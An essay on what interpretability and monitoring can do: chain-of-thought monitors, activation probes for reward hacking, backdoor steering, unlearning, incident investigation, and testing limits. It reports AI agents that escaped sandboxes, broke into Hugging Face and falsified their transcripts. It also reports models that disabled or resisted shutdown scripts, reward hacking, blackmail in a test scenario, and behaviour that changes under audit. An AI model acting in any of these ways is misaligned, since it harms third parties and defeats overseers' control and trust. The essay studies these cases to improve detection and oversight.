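In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system needs only a reliable connection between what the agents write and what they later do, not an account of how their networks work.

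When a model doesn't write down what matters, a probe may find it in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) and probes that detect it as the model works. Parts of a model that people can interpret aren't necessarily better detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

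A fitted regularity is enough for detection if its error rates are low enough for how often the problem occurs. Suppose a probe detects 95% of reward hacking and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 involves reward hacking, 100,000 runs will produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven will be real.

A detector based on a correlation fails when the correlation no longer holds, for instance if training penalises whatever the detector picks up. A detector based on a known mechanism may miss the same misbehaviour in a model that produces it another way.

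### Steering a model

To change a model's behaviour, researchers need to know what an intervention will do, and a correlation isn't enough to establish that. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) in 16 models. Steering along a direction from a probe designed to detect such behaviour worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction they built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

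The required knowledge can still be quite shallow. Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors single neurons add to a model's activations steer it about as well as trained methods do, and using them doesn't require tracing a full circuit. But researchers do have to measure all the important effects at the steering strength being used. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

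A model's behaviour can be a poor guide to whether something has been removed from it. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and developers commonly judge them by whether the model does worse on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Hiding it may be enough for a company that controls all access to its model, but a company that releases the weights needs to know whether the knowledge is still there, because other people can retrain the model to recover it.

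### Finding the cause of an incident

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied mostly on the agents' own words. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. The agents had looked into how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. According to Henry, nothing in the reports indicates that anyone examined the main model's activations, and afterwards neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could run the model.

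An investigation has to find something that, if changed, would have prevented the incident. A plausible story that fits the transcripts is not enough, since several stories may fit. But investigators don't always need to look inside the model. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This confirmed the explanation for Gemini, but the organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

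The cause of a model's behavior often lies in its training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two faults in a version of Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the "teacher" model that had written its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed the faults, but removing the prompts did not. Filtering out the obviously bad examples would have left the problem in place. The explanation is precise enough to suggest a remedy, though Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data passed on the faults.

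Evidence from activations becomes more valuable when neither transcripts nor experiments with prompts can distinguish the possible causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators natural language autoencoders' descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. These investigators did better than those without the descriptions, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Because the descriptions sometimes include made-up details, an investigator would still need to confirm the answer by changing the suspected cause.

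### Assurance about untested situations

Testing gives only limited assurance about untested cases. If n random tests reveal no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both, which wasn't true of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

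OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Together, these methods cover more than any one would alone, but they can't show that a failure never happens.

A description of a network's mechanism could in principle show that nothing in the network would lead to a particular dangerous behaviour. The description would have to include every part that might contribute, even parts that are inactive in ordinary use, since the behaviour might depend on them. To anticipate problems in models that don't exist yet, researchers would also have to know which mechanisms future training will produce.

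In *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, Nanda no longer expects guarantees of this kind, because he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give them. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, describes a more modest hope of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. That would make Amodei's check-up more achievable, since he asks only for a high probability of finding problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

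### Giving a person grounds to contest a decision

Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know which facts about her it depended on, so that she can check whether they are correct and whether the lender may use them. She may also want to know what would have changed the outcome. A behaviour-describing explanation can provide this information if someone has tested it by altering her record and running the model again, though it might not satisfy the law.

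An explanation given to a rejected applicant has to be right about her own case. The postcode rule agrees with the lender's model, but it would wrongly suggest that moving house would help. An accurate list of the neurons involved wouldn't help her either. Evidence from inside the model becomes important when the lender may be dishonest, because a model can behave differently when it detects an audit. If the lender uses a model simple enough to read, as Rudin advises, the same rules describe the decisions and produce them, so the applicant doesn't have to choose between a readable description and the actual mechanism.

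### Learning science from a model

Models have become better at predicting the sequences of DNA and proteins, but Amodei notes that the patterns they find are often hard to understand and give biologists little insight. An explanation that describes a model's mechanism has an advantage here, because knowing which combination of features the model relies on may give a biologist a hypothesis. The explanation has to be precise enough for an experiment on real proteins to prove it wrong, but it needn't account for every activation.

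A biologist who skipped that experiment could mistake the model's mechanism for the cell's, much as someone could wrongly conclude from the pneumonia model that asthma protects people.

Some researchers study neural networks for their own sake, so discovering a mechanism is worthwhile to them even if it has no further use. Google DeepMind accepts that its practical goals matter less for these researchers, but would still want them to test their explanations on objective tasks, because a satisfying explanation can be false.
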